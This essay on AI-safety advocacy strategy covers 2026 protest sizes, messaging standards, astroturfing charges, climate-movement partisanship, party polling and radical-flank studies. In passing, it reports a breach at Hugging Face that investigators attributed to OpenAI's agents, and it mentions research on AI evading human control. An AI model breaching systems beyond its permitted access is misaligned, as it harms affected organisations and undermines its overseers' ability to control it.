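A movement can also keep people away by committing them to its reasons as well as its demand. The website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book advertises a march in Washington for a treaty banning superintelligence. The announcement, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, justifies the demand in a statement beginning "We believe", which says that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods. A sympathiser who commented on *Conditional Kickstarter for the Don't Build It March* agreed with the demand and might have come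 anyway, but objected to statements of belief that seemed to speak for everyone at the march. Another supporter checked the pledges in 2026 and found little more than 1,000.

PauseAI's rules avoid this problem by asking for both plain speech and epistemic standards. Its *Communication Strategy* tells volunteers to use simple language and stress uncertainty. They shouldn't name a year for AGI or say that AI will take over, only that there is a significant chance of things going wrong soon. They must not spread rumours, or hide how worried they are in order to protect their credibility. People with very different estimates of the risk could follow these rules honestly, although no organisation can check everything its volunteers say or write.

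### How big did the protests get?

Thane Ruthenis, a LessWrong writer, argued in *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* (2025) that advocates had neglected the general public. He thought more alarming papers would not move most AI researchers, because people who know a subject well are hard to persuade and most researchers had already made up their minds. But he had doubts about small protests. He feared that people who first heard about extinction risk from what looked like a fringe group would be harder to convince later. Elmore replied that small protests are the only way to get big ones and that he had no evidence they backfire. When he asked for her evidence, she conceded that there isn't a great dataset, because too many other things affect every historical case.

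One participant in the discussion had joined protests against an American internet copyright bill and a new railway station in Stuttgart. Both had been large almost from the start, and he doubted that a protest movement that stayed small for many months would suddenly grow. Another replied that existing organisations matter when something happens. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, Germany's strong environmental movement helped to turn alarm into mass protests, while in other countries the same news led to almost nothing.

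The autumn of 2026 tested that idea, because the AI safety movement had organisers in place when Coxon resigned. Their protests had grown since 2025, when a PauseAI organiser put attendance in San Francisco at a steady 25 to 40. But Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted only about two dozen people outside a technology conference in September 2026, though the Thursday morning timing probably reduced turnout. In London, the crowds in February and November seem to have been similar in size, judging by News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

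| Protest in 2026 | Turnout | Main demand | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, February | More than 300 | Heads of AI companies should publicly support a pause | Yeni Şafak |
| San Francisco, March | A few dozen to a couple of hundred | Companies should commit to a pause if all the others do | Transformer |
| San Francisco, July | Low hundreds | The same | Sloan |
| San Francisco, September | About two dozen | Stop the AI race | Torrez |
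| San Francisco, November | About 150 | A US–China treaty banning superintelligence | enikos.gr |
| London, November | Hundreds | A pause and tighter regulation | A News |

These rough counts give no sign that turnout rose with public alarm. But Stop the AI Race announced rallies in about 20 cities in November, so it was spreading even if no single crowd was large. A speaker at the March protest writes in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* that virtually everyone came because of a personal connection, though organisers had put a lot of work into leaflets. This may explain why publicity did so little.

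Disagreement with the message is probably not the main obstacle. A PauseAI volunteer who has handed out leaflets says that nearly everyone dislikes AI, and that between a quarter and a half of the people they meet have heard of extinction risk or are open to the idea. The strongest resistance comes from people who think social change is impossible.

Leicht warned about a mass movement. A few hundred people are too few to be one, so the worst dangers he describes have barely had a chance to appear.

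### Has a bigger cause taken over?

Leicht expected popular causes to absorb the movement, especially in the run-up to a populist election in 2028. Jasmine Sun makes the related prediction in *AI populism's warning shots* that most people who protest about AI from now on will care less about AI itself than about how it affects their existing beliefs and political aims.

It hasn't happened to the safety protests yet. The speaker at the March rally thought most of the crowd considered AI quite likely to kill everyone. Yeni Şafak quotes three of the November marchers in London, all of whom talked about extinction. One of them, a 33-year-old called Chris, was careful to distinguish it from cyber security. Three marchers may not be typical. Opponents of data centres have built a far larger cause, but they built it elsewhere, and Spotlight PA points out that even theirs is a series of separate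 local fights.

After about a year of thinking it over, an organiser at PauseAI concluded that extinction should be at the front of everything the group does. When PauseAI protested that Google DeepMind had broken safety commitments made at a summit in Seoul, the protesters used all their signs and speeches to explain what this had to do with human survival. The organiser used to think that people who joined for other reasons would come to worry about extinction later, as people who turn vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. But when the administrators of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, agreed to share PauseAI's material, it got no response. Campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention.

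So far this organiser's account counts against Leicht's prediction, because people would have to join the movement before they could capture it. It is equally a problem for McCoy, who wants AI safety to draw on the strength of larger groups. But it is only one account, and a trade union or a parents' association might have responded better than a Facebook group.

A coalition may also make its original members uncomfortable. PauseAI organised the February march in London with Pull the Plug and several other groups. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) describes the writer's mixed feelings after attending, which was their first protest. The writer expects superintelligence to kill everyone but otherwise welcomes progress in AI and thinks worries about water use are "dumb". *You should come to the AI protest*, an appeal to hesitant AI safety supporters before the July march in San Francisco,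 argues that careful people can steer a coalition only by turning up, because if they stay home, only "the noise" will be left.

### Does organising make public concern look fake?

Leicht's worry about fake-looking support depends on how politicians interpret a protest. He argues that they care about 5,000 angry protesters as evidence of a wider public mood, rather than for their votes, and that the evidence is much weaker if a funder recruited the protesters and told them where to stand. He thinks the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 because senators believed the opposition was genuine, and that PauseAI's part in the opposition was too small to undermine that belief.

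The accusations he predicted have come. Andreessen and Sacks both questioned who was really behind the warnings, Andreessen by talking of dark money and Sacks by attacking Humans First. In September, *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) covered events in San Francisco, in Poland and at OpenAI's office in Bellevue, with "protests" in quotation marks. Welborn (2026) ran the same headline on the conservative site HotAir five days later. Even Sloan, a friendly marcher who loved the marching band in July, asked in brackets who had paid for it.

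It is much less clear that the accusations of astroturfing have worked. Leicht predicted that suspicion would spread from organised groups to all public support for regulation. But politicians can check that support without trusting any organiser, because polls include people who have never protested, and residents voted against data centres by secret ballot. Senators still held their hearing on rogue AI that autumn. Such accusations can do more damage to a march or a flood of phone calls, which are hard to interpret without knowing who arranged them.

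Leicht's own alternative may be more exposed to the charge than PauseAI, which states its demand in its name. He would have separate groups speak for young people, workers or artists, each on its own issue. He had already argued in a February 2025 post that a more varied set of organisations could take more chances and would be less vulnerable. One advantage he sees in such groups is that they "aren't identifiable as primarily safety-focused". That description is accurate if a group's members chose its issue themselves. But if an AI safety funder set the group up, an opponent who traces its funding will find that it is a front, as Sacks claimed Humans First was.

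John Sherman had a more basic objection. He asked Leicht how he dared to tell him that he couldn't rally his friends and neighbours to fight for their survival. He wrote that it is not for a small group in San Francisco to decide who gets to know about the greatest risk to their families. Leicht answered that he had nothing against people getting involved, but that he opposed organisations that set out to build a movement as a strategy. He added that if Sherman was right about the public, nobody needed to build one.

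This is a fair answer to the accusation that he wants to keep people ignorant. People can have a right to be warned without anyone having a right to money for a campaign. But few successful movements would pass his test. Somebody had to organise and pay for the American campaign for women's votes, one of Elmore's examples, and that didn't make the women who wanted to vote any less sincere.

### Whom have officials listened to?

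Officials responded to AI in 2026, but seldom because of marches. Leicht told ChinaTalk in August that AI's hacking abilities were frightening senior American officials, including the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Leicht said Bessent became involved because worried banks contacted the Treasury. Senators reacted to the Hugging Face breach, and British lawmakers signed ControlAI's statement after private briefings. Protesters have had more success against data centres.

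Leicht concludes that good safety policy needs informed officials more than it needs an excited public. He fears that excited voters would bring about the wrong rules, such as strict limits on public products, which would encourage companies to keep their most dangerous models in-house. So he hasn't changed his mind about a movement, but he thinks one of its aims, a modest, coordinated slowdown, might work.

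Some of his forecasts in the same interview already look outdated. He doubted that catastrophic risk would become a major political issue, because he could think of few incidents that would push people to act without being catastrophes themselves. Within weeks, a resignation and a breach that did no known harm to ordinary people helped bring about a Senate hearing and a bill to ban superintelligence. He also thought AI might get fairly little attention in the midterms, which was more accurate for extinction risk than for data centres.

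Influence gained through officials can be lost quickly. Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on his first day, and European lawmakers have delayed and slimmed down key parts of the EU's AI Act, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. In 2025 the Social Change Lab found that most advocacy relied on experts, moved slowly and had little connection with the public. Its researchers thought a social movement could press companies and governments to be as cautious as the public wants. One of them, Cathy Rogers, told Transformer that many technical and policy people underestimate how well the public can understand a complex subject. The Lab's report makes a reasonable case for trying to build a movement, but the marches of 2026 were too small to show whether an organised public would make safety laws harder to undo.

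The marchers may have come closest to success with a company. Around the time of the July march, the Anthropic Institute said in a post that Sloan quotes that it expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. This is close to what Stop the AI Race was demanding, but it depends on verification systems that don't exist yet. Nobody has shown that the protests prompted the statement.

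Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade. It combined pressure on lawmakers with growing popular support, and it defeated an industry deeply embedded in the economy. Miller says it changed the public's mind very quickly. But if Coxon's warning is right, AI safety campaigners have only until 2030, and the abolitionists took much longer. The act that banned the trade came twenty years after they founded their committee in 1787, and slavery itself lasted about three decades more.

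## What does the climate campaign show about alarm and party politics?

The climate campaign is a closer precedent for AI safety than abolition, and both sides of the messaging dispute cite it. People who want plainer warnings about AI point to decades of careful scientific reports that changed too little. Defenders of strict standards note that a popular cause came to divide Democrats and Republicans, and they suspect that frightening slogans helped divide them.

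### Schneider's double bind

In the summer of 1988, drought, heat and forest fires put the greenhouse effect on American magazine covers and television news. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider had warned about it for years, so the coverage pleased him, but it also made him uneasy. In *The greenhouse effect and the U.S. summer of 1988*, Schneider (1988) complained that most stories showed dried-up rivers and burning trees with hardly any science. If the next summer was cold and wet, scientists could lose the public's interest and some of their credibility.

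The climate scientist Stephen Schneider thought scientists were in a "double ethical bind". Loyalty to the scientific method obliged them to state every caveat, but they also wanted to prevent a disaster, which meant reaching the public. A twenty-second television spot could reach 50 million people but had no room for caveats. He said much the same to Discover magazine in October 1989. Scientists needed media coverage to win broad support, he said, "so we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements" and hardly mention their doubts. He said no formula could resolve this and each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, adding, "I hope that means being both."

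Opponents usually left out that last sentence and the phrase "double ethical bind", which made a complaint about soundbites read like advice to exaggerate. ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009) describes a hostile editorial in a Detroit newspaper. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon wrote in a physics society's newsletter that Schneider had said "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". According to Times Higher Education's *No grey areas in a green's world*, Schneider never said this, and it wasn't in the Discover article. Simon told the editor about the error after the issue had gone to print. But Schneider (1996) replied that even Simon's corrected version was out of context, and that he had explained the context to Simon months earlier.

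Schneider's defence is mostly fair. By "honest" he meant covering all the caveats in depth, and by "effective" he meant presenting all the plausible threats. Nobody had time for either on television. Still, in his 1988 editorial he also wrote of trade-offs between "worthy but conflicting values". When people talk about balancing honesty against something else, even with regret, their opponents can quote them.

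He proposed two ways out of the bind. The first was to find metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. He compared a region's summer weather to the roll of a 120-sided die, with some faces hot, some cold, some wet and some dry. Greenhouse gases replace a few of the cold faces with hot ones. Nobody can tell from one hot summer whether the die is loaded, but the gases build up while people wait for more rolls. The second was to publish at several lengths, from editorials to articles to books, so that anyone who wanted the caveats could find them. He also urged scientists to say which of their probabilities are subjective, and to separate the odds of an event, which are a scientific matter, from the decision about how to respond, which is a value judgment.

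AI safety advocates could copy most of this. If Jacob Coxon's posts had linked to a longer article giving his reasons, his critics would have found it harder to say that he had no evidence. The die is harder to imitate, because climate scientists could compare new summers with a long record of old ones, and no such record exists for superintelligence. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a little above 10% is subjective in Schneider's sense, and he presented it as his personal view.

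James Hansen of NASA made a bolder claim in 1988. Around the time of a congressional hearing, he said he was 99% certain the greenhouse effect had arrived. Many climate scientists thought the evidence wasn't yet that strong, and a few rebuked him in public. But the warming continued, and it is hard to show that his confidence damaged the climate campaign, because Republican and Democratic voters didn't split over the issue until several years later.

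### How the environment became a party issue

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, studied the American partisan split over the environment partly for its lessons for AI safety. His *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* shows that the split is recent and was not inevitable. Support for environmental spending rose during the 1980s, faster among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 1990 more than 70% of each party wanted the government to spend more. On similar questions, Gallup found a gap between the parties of 15 points in 1997 and more than 50 points in 2021. When Pew surveyed 17 rich countries in 2021, seven had no significant political divide on the issue, and the American divide was almost twice as wide as any other. South Koreans see about as much conflict between parties as Americans do, but they hardly disagree about the environment.

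The Senate unanimously ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and Ronald Reagan called it a monumental achievement. In 1992, under George H. W. Bush, the Senate approved the United Nations climate convention without recording individual votes.

By then each side had begun to gain partisan allies. Al Gore, a Democratic congressman, had led hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research. After the summer of 1988, environmental groups that had worked separately on forests, air pollution or energy found a common cause in global warming. Senator Timothy Wirth, a Democrat, said that conserving energy would be right "even if the theory of global warming is wrong". He was candid, but anyone who suspected environmentalists of using the climate as a pretext could quote him.

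On the other side, fossil-fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 and spent tens of millions of dollars on advertisements and political contributions. Conservative think tanks joined in later. One institute produced most of their sceptical publications until about 1996, when others took up the subject seriously.

Two defeats in the 1990s deepened the division. In 1993 President Clinton, with Gore as his vice-president, proposed an energy tax that covered nuclear and hydroelectric power, although neither burns fossil fuel. Industries demanded exemptions, the plan collapsed, and members of Congress who had backed it suffered for it in the 1994 election, when Republicans won the House. The new majority's hearings then featured about as many climate sceptics as mainstream climate scientists, and journalists began to describe the science as unsettled. In 1997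 the Senate voted unanimously against any treaty that restricted rich countries but not developing ones, but that December Gore flew to Kyoto and rescued a treaty with those terms.

The Clinton administration promoted the Kyoto treaty in the media, and conservative think tanks campaigned against it. Researchers who surveyed the public before and after found that overall support for action hadn't changed. Strong Democrats had moved towards the president's policy and strong Republicans had moved away from it, and the two shifts cancelled out. Gore's 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth* similarly led more Democrats to become activists and more Republicans to become sceptics.

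Heninger argues in AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* that the movement gained nothing from having a party of its own. Congress passed far fewer major environmental laws after 1990 than in the three decades before. Presidents also kept reversing each other, and the United States signed Kyoto, abandoned it, joined the Paris agreement, left it and rejoined. These reversals are stronger evidence of damage than the count of laws, which probably exaggerates it because a country that already has laws on clean air and water has fewer left to pass.

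### The message, the money and the messenger

Political science research suggests that voters reacted more to who was speaking than to how alarming the message was. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2021) compared news coverage with climate scepticism in nearly 200 polls from 1986 to 2014. According to a summary by Big Think, Republican voters became more sceptical after Democratic politicians spoke up for climate science more often, while changes in opinion didn't predict what the politicians said. The two researchers also ran an experiment in which nearly 3,000 adults read about the scientific consensus along with a cue from either a Republican or a Democrat, and the results supported the same conclusion.

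Corporations and conservatives spent heavily to spread uncertainty about climate change, as the American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* recounts, and Republican doubt is usually attributed to industry money. But in an article for the Breakthrough Institute, Merkley and Stecula object that conservative news outlets carried a more mixed message than this explanation implies. Republicans mostly heard about the danger from politicians they already disliked.

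Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who follow the news closely are more likely to doubt global warming, but following the news makes no difference to whether they reject evolution. Their doubts about the climate seem to have come largely from political leaders. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) explains that people rely on party cues especially when they can't judge a technical question for themselves. Few voters can judge whether a superintelligence would resist correction.

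Donors and lobbyists helped entrench the parties' positions. According to an article published by LSE (2024), environmental groups found Democrats easier to influence and their opponents found Republicans easier, until each side was attached to one party and the parties began to enforce discipline. *Red, Green, and Blue* (Karol, 2019) shows that these groups and the parties changed each other. In the 1970s, the personal characteristics that predicted voters' opinions on the environment also predicted legislators' votes. Later, legislators had reason to set aside their own views to please their party's new allies.

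Heninger attributes much of the partisan split to decisions that environmentalists could have made differently, above all their failure to find Republican allies while they could. *A review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"* found very little support for the claim that Republicans were still open to persuasion in the early 1990s, and complained that Heninger seemed to expect the movement to conjure up a Republican Al Gore. The reviewer would have rejected his report at an academic conference. Perhaps the split was inevitable once environmental policy threatened fossil-fuel companies' profits, because both sides were strong enough to win over a party.

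That would explain the timing, but not why other countries with large energy industries avoided such a wide partisan split. Alarming language explains the split even less well. Americans heard some of the most dramatic warnings in 1988, while Republican support for environmental protection was still rising, and people in other rich countries heard similar warnings without dividing so sharply. So climate is poor evidence that frightening messages make an issue partisan, and much better evidence that a campaign suffers when one party's leaders become its main voice.

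### Sorting the public by values

Climate Outreach, a British charity, tries to find messages and messengers for people who don't already agree. For example, a parish priest or a doctor might reach someone who would ignore an activist. The charity's Britain Talks Climate project began with a survey of 10,385 people and divides the public into seven groups by core values, because people of the same age and income may see the world very differently. The charity works out what moves each group and whom it trusts, then publishes the results as a free toolkit and trains people to use it.

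Organisations from local councils to the UN's climate panel have used this work, which shows that communicators find it useful but not that it changes audiences' minds. Britain has had little partisan division over the climate, but the Britain Talks Climate toolkit can't be the reason, because Margaret Thatcher was calling for international action in 1989, long before the toolkit existed.

A communications adviser with more than ten years in climate work has proposed an equivalent for AI safety. He predicts that it would shift opinion in the groups it targeted by between a few percentage points and the low teens. He took that range from research on social movements, which did not test messages tailored to values. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give half of one group the message designed for it and the other half a message designed for a different group, then ask both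 halves the same questions a few months later. If the tailored message did no better, campaigners could stop sorting people into groups.

The part about messengers looks more promising because it fits what Merkley and Stecula found. For example, a Republican sheriff who worries about AI may win more support for AI safety in his county than a better slogan would.

### Should AI experts keep quiet about other politics?

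Scientists have long disagreed about how involved they should be in politics. Stanford News Service's *Schneider ponders whether scientists should advocate public policy* reports that Schneider once asked a seminar whether a "scientific advocate" was a contradiction in terms. He thought most people would have said yes twenty years earlier, but had since become more tolerant of advocacy by scientists, up to a point.

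A physicist who now works on messaging at ControlAI advises AI experts not to take public sides on political subjects other than AI. He distinguishes influencers, whose followers care about their opinions on everything, from professionals, whose audience wants their expertise. His example is a political scandal about alpine worms, which he invented to avoid starting an argument about a real one. An AI expert who posts an angry opinion about the worms won't change anyone's mind and will lose the people in their audience who disagree. The AI industry can also show the post to politicians on the other side as a reason to ignore the expert and their colleagues. If an interviewer asks about the worms, the expert can say that the subject is outside their expertise.

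The physicist's real example is a conversation between Bernie Sanders and Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton made several political digs that Sanders probably agreed with, and each time Sanders steered him back to AI. The physicist concludes that even friendly politicians want an expert to stick to his subject. That may be right, but an interviewer with an hour to talk to a Nobel laureate has other reasons to keep him on topic.

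Several readers doubted that this would work. One called it folk wisdom from a profession whose influence is at a low point, because the public already assumes that officially neutral experts lean left. The reader argued that people are good at guessing what an expert leaves unsaid, and trust her less when she pretends to have no opinion. One example was doctors who had supported limits on gatherings during the Covid pandemic but approved of protests for social justice. The reader thought such a doctor should first give the evidence about infection outdoors, then say separately that she believes the cause justifies the risk.

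This is Schneider's distinction between odds and values, and it resolves most of the disagreement. The doctors' politics affected their advice, so their patients needed to know about it. An AI researcher's opinion on abortion doesn't affect her estimate of p(doom), so she can keep it to herself without deceiving anyone. But if she dislikes all regulation, or thinks no company should grow as large as Google, she should also say so when a committee asks her whether to ban superintelligence.

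Another reader suggested that AI safety needs outspoken experts on both political sides, so that everyone hears the warning from somebody they like. This might work for a few famous people, but most experts aren't famous, and the physicist replied that they may be the first informed person a listener has heard on the subject. Neither he nor his critics had measured how much harm a stray political post does. Merkley and Stecula studied politicians, whose party everyone knows, so their results don't settle that question.

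### Where the American parties stand

Since September 2026 the White House has opposed the warnings more openly. Trump rejects a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report for the Associated Press in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Vice President Vance asked why the largest AI companies were begging for regulation and suggested that safety might be a "Trojan horse" to protect them from smaller rivals, as The Dossier, a newsletter, reported approvingly. Opponents can also tie AI to older political disputes. The newsletter calls the proposed agreement with China a second Paris climate deal and identifies one of the movement's main funders as a major donor to Kamala Harris.

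In Congress, the parties are less clearly divided. The best-known bill to ban superintelligence comes from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, both on the left, but the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach at Hugging Face. The AI industry hasn't chosen a party either. Its largest political network, Leading the Future, has one affiliate for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans, HR NEWS reports. That could still change, as it did for fossil-fuel companies, which had no strong preference for Republicans before the 1990s.

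Voters in both parties are wary, Democrats more so. The table combines two national polls, including AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), with a survey of likely Georgia voters, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026).

| Opinion, September–October 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk that people lose the ability to decide without AI | 68% | 55% | 13 | The Pulse of NH |
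| AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 | The Pulse of NH |
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 | The Pulse of NH |
| Government should do more to regulate AI (Georgia) | 82% | 61% | 21 | Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 | AP-NORC |
| High risk of greater economic inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 | The Pulse of NH |
| Opposed to more AI data centres (Georgia) | 79% | 47% | 32 | Atlanta Journal-Constitution |

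Most Republicans therefore disagree with their own president about the pace of AI. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue, since 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more and 39% trust neither. One Republican in Georgia told the newspaper that both the government and the companies should be accountable for AI.

But the gap between the parties on the pace of AI is already wider than the 15-point gap Gallup found on the environment in 1997. The questions differ, so this is only a rough warning. In July 2023, equal shares of both parties told YouGov that AI could eventually threaten humanity. A gap may have opened since then, or that question may have been too easy to agree with to reveal one.

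The widest gaps between the parties are on inequality and data centres, which complicates Alex McCoy's plan to build a broad coalition on everyday harms. AP-NORC likewise found that the parties differ over whether the government should prioritise limiting AI's environmental damage, but give similar weight to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. An AI campaign that leads with water or carbon emissions may therefore divide the parties as the climate movement has, while one that leads with jobs or human control starts with similar support from both. Extinction is harder to place. Its gap in percentage points is among the smaller ones, partly because fewer people see a high risk of extinction than of the other dangers. But Democrats are still about two-thirds more likely than Republicans to see a high risk, a proportional gap similar to the one for opposing data centres.

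Heninger compares AI safety today to the climate movement in the 1980s, when it could still choose its allies. In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, he advises the movement to find allies in both parties, avoid taking positions on unrelated issues, and keep working with a party after it turns hostile. By that advice, a ban on superintelligence needs a prominent Republican sponsor more than another progressive one. He also warns against badly designed bills, because each defeat gives opponents something to rally against, and recommends local campaigns because they often cut across party lines. Opinion in Georgia partly supports him, since nearly half the Republicans there oppose more data centres, despite a 32-point gap between the parties.

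Heninger is less sure about messaging. He thinks both underselling and overselling a danger can destroy trust, and he favours stating uncertainty in numbers and keeping facts separate from policy demands. One reader asked for examples of campaigns that had succeeded with such high standards, since almost none seem to have them, and the history of the climate campaign doesn't provide a clear one.

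### Where the comparison breaks down

Several heads of AI companies have warned the public that their products might end civilisation, which oil companies didn't do, and some now say they want a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. This gives AI warnings an authority that climate scientists never had from industry. But it also lets Vance accuse the people raising the alarm of protecting profits, an accusation that climate campaigners could make against sceptics. The industry is also divided. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, has called the fears "made up".

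The harm from AI is also visible in a different way. Everyone feels a hot summer, yet no single summer proves that the climate has changed. Hardly anyone felt the Hugging Face breach, but investigators could establish that OpenAI's agents had done it. People disagree instead about whether a breach like that makes a later catastrophe more likely, and no measurement comparable to temperature can settle the question. By October 2026, the AI Incident Database had listed more than 260 incidents that year, but it mixes harms of many kinds, so a rising total wouldn't show that AI was becoming harder to control.

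The greatest difference between the climate and AI safety campaigns may be how much time they have. The climate movement lost Republican support through most of the 1990s and has been trying to win it back since, while the damage accumulated gradually. AI safety could recover from a similar mistake if superintelligence is decades away, but if Coxon is right that it will arrive by the end of the decade, one president who refuses to act could use up most of the remaining time.

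## Can some groups simplify while others keep their standards?

Many people who worry about AI would like to divide the work as the climate movement did, with scientists writing reports and activists organising marches. Campaigners and video makers would speak simply to the public, while researchers would keep speaking precisely to officials and each other. Cathy Rogers of the Social Change Lab told Transformer that this variety worked for the climate movement because its groups shared the goal of limiting global warming. She wasn't sure that groups worried about AI could agree on a goal.

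The case for dividing the work is partly about skill. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum received nine emails about AI safety in one week, averaging 2,699 words. They wouldn't have changed a word, but thought that people who enjoy long arguments rarely know how to reach someone with a few minutes to spare. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who runs the non-profit Palisade Research, thinks there is now plenty of research on how AI can evade human control and too few people who can explain it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026).

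Outsiders also have audiences that safety groups lack. By April 2026, the videos ControlAI had posted on its own YouTube channel since the start of 2025 had just over 8,000 views in total, while one video it paid for on someone else's channel had 1.6 million. Janet Oganah, who makes TikTok videos about AI and work, says about 70% of her viewers are women and that they might not otherwise hear from AI safety advocates.

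None of this requires anyone to lower their standards. A campaigner who says in ten words something a researcher would gladly sign has only taken over the job of explaining it. But if the campaigner says something the researcher knows is false, and the researcher keeps quiet because it draws a crowd, then the movement has excused some of its members from telling the truth. (MIRI also believes in a division of labour, but it wants to be the group that is more candid than the others.)

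### When outsiders can't tell the groups apart

Leicht expects people to judge everything called "AI safety" by a popular movement's worst moments. Few people know the field's arguments, so a protest or a clumsy video may be the first they hear of it, and opponents have an incentive to blame the whole field for one group's mistakes. As a precedent, he cites the damage to AI safety from the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur whose foundation had funded some of the field's work.

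Opponents already treat the groups as one. David Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. Merve Hickok, who heads a non-profit focused on AI fairness and accountability, told the Washington Post that policymakers now see AI safety as something to either embrace or resist.

Suppose five groups each reach 100,000 people, and 40% of them trust AI safety groups enough to act on what they hear. Each group then gets 40,000 people to act. Now suppose one group starts to exaggerate and doubles its audience to 200,000, but journalists expose the exaggeration and the share of people who trust AI safety groups falls to 30%.

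| People moved to act | Before | If outsiders blame all five groups | If outsiders blame only the exaggerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exaggerating group | 40,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Each of the four careful groups | 40,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| All five together | 200,000 | 180,000 | 220,000 |

The exaggerating group gains 20,000 people whether outsiders blame it alone or every group, so it has no reason to stop. When outsiders blame every group, the careful groups lose 40,000 people between them, and the movement loses 20,000 overall. The exaggerating group would still gain people as long as trust stayed above 20%, but the movement as a whole would lose people if trust fell below about 33%. With twenty groups instead of five, the movement would lose people if trust fell from 40% to just 38%.

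A group that exaggerates can bring careful groups attention as well as blame. If its publicity brought each careful group a third more listeners, those groups would lose nothing. Coxon's posts, which were blunt but apparently sincere, seemed to make legislators more willing to meet groups he had no connection to. Nobody has measured how much attention or blame spills over in AI safety.

Some audiences can also tell the groups apart. The senators who heard testimony from the heads of METR and Apollo Research presumably knew that those organisations test models rather than organise marches. Most voters probably don't know this, so the groups' shared reputation is most at risk with voters, the audience campaigners are most tempted to exaggerate to.

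### Do radicals make moderates look reasonable?

Radicals might even improve moderates' reputation by making them seem sensible in comparison. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two experiments with 2,772 people in total.

In the first experiment, participants read about an invented animal rights group. Some read that it held peaceful marches, and others that it blocked the offices of meat producers, threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks and in some cases advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, peaceful group. Average support for this second group was 5.01 among people who had read about the marches and 5.25 among those who had read about the disruptive tactics. The second experiment used climate groups and a longer rating scale. The radicals in it damaged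 fossil-fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. Support for the moderates rose from 69.3 to 73.2, and willingness to sign their petition or attend their event rose from 48.9 to 53.1.

Both increases in support amount to about 0.14 standard deviations, half the average effect of the frightening messages in Tannenbaum's review. The radicals' tactics also reduced their own support. In the animal rights experiment, they lost almost a full point, about four times what the moderates gained.

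The researchers also varied what the radicals demanded. Some participants read about a climate group that wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and others about one that wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. The extreme demand did not measurably help the moderates in that experiment. In the animal rights experiment, it made people identify with the moderates slightly more but not support them more. MIRI makes a radical demand but pursues it with books and briefings, so the study gives little support to the hope that its call for a worldwide halt will make a transparency law look modest.

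The result also depends on people seeing two separate groups. Participants read about one group right after the other, which makes the contrast easier to notice than in real life. Simpson and colleagues warn that if opponents convince the public that the radicals and the moderates are one group, the benefit could shrink or turn into harm. Leicht considers this likely in AI safety, because the same funders often pay for both campaigners and policy experts.

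Other studies have had mixed results. In six earlier experiments by Willer, Feinberg and Chloe Kovacheff, extreme protests made people identify less with the movement behind them, the Stanford Graduate School of Business reports. That is compatible with the later finding, since a group can harm itself and still make other groups in the movement look better. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, describes two experiments that used invented newspaper articles, one about a British campaign for sustainable university catering (485 participants) and the other about an American campaign against fracking (455). A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the first experiment, but only lowered support for the radicals in the second.

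Evidence from real protests is rarer. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protest group Just Stop Oil spent a week trying to block London's M25 motorway in November 2022. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, within two weeks. Both groups were already well known by name, which few AI safety organisations are.

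Policy also changed after Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked its tactics, and the group said its direct action hadn't achieved its goals. But Transformer reports that the Social Change Lab credits the group with making home insulation a much more prominent issue, and that more moderate groups went on to win changes in policy. It's hard to know how much those groups would have won without the roadblocks. Rogers, who works with the Lab, accepts that a radical flank can also taint a whole movement, particularly if it turns to violence.

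### Paying creators to explain AI

Safety groups have delegated much of their simplifying to professional video makers. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 of their projects by April 2026 and, according to its application form, planned to spend $100,000 a month. The first Frame Fellowship chose 11 creators from more than 150 applicants and required 60% of their work over eight weeks to be about AI's effects on society. The organisers counted more than 260 pieces of content and about 7 million views.

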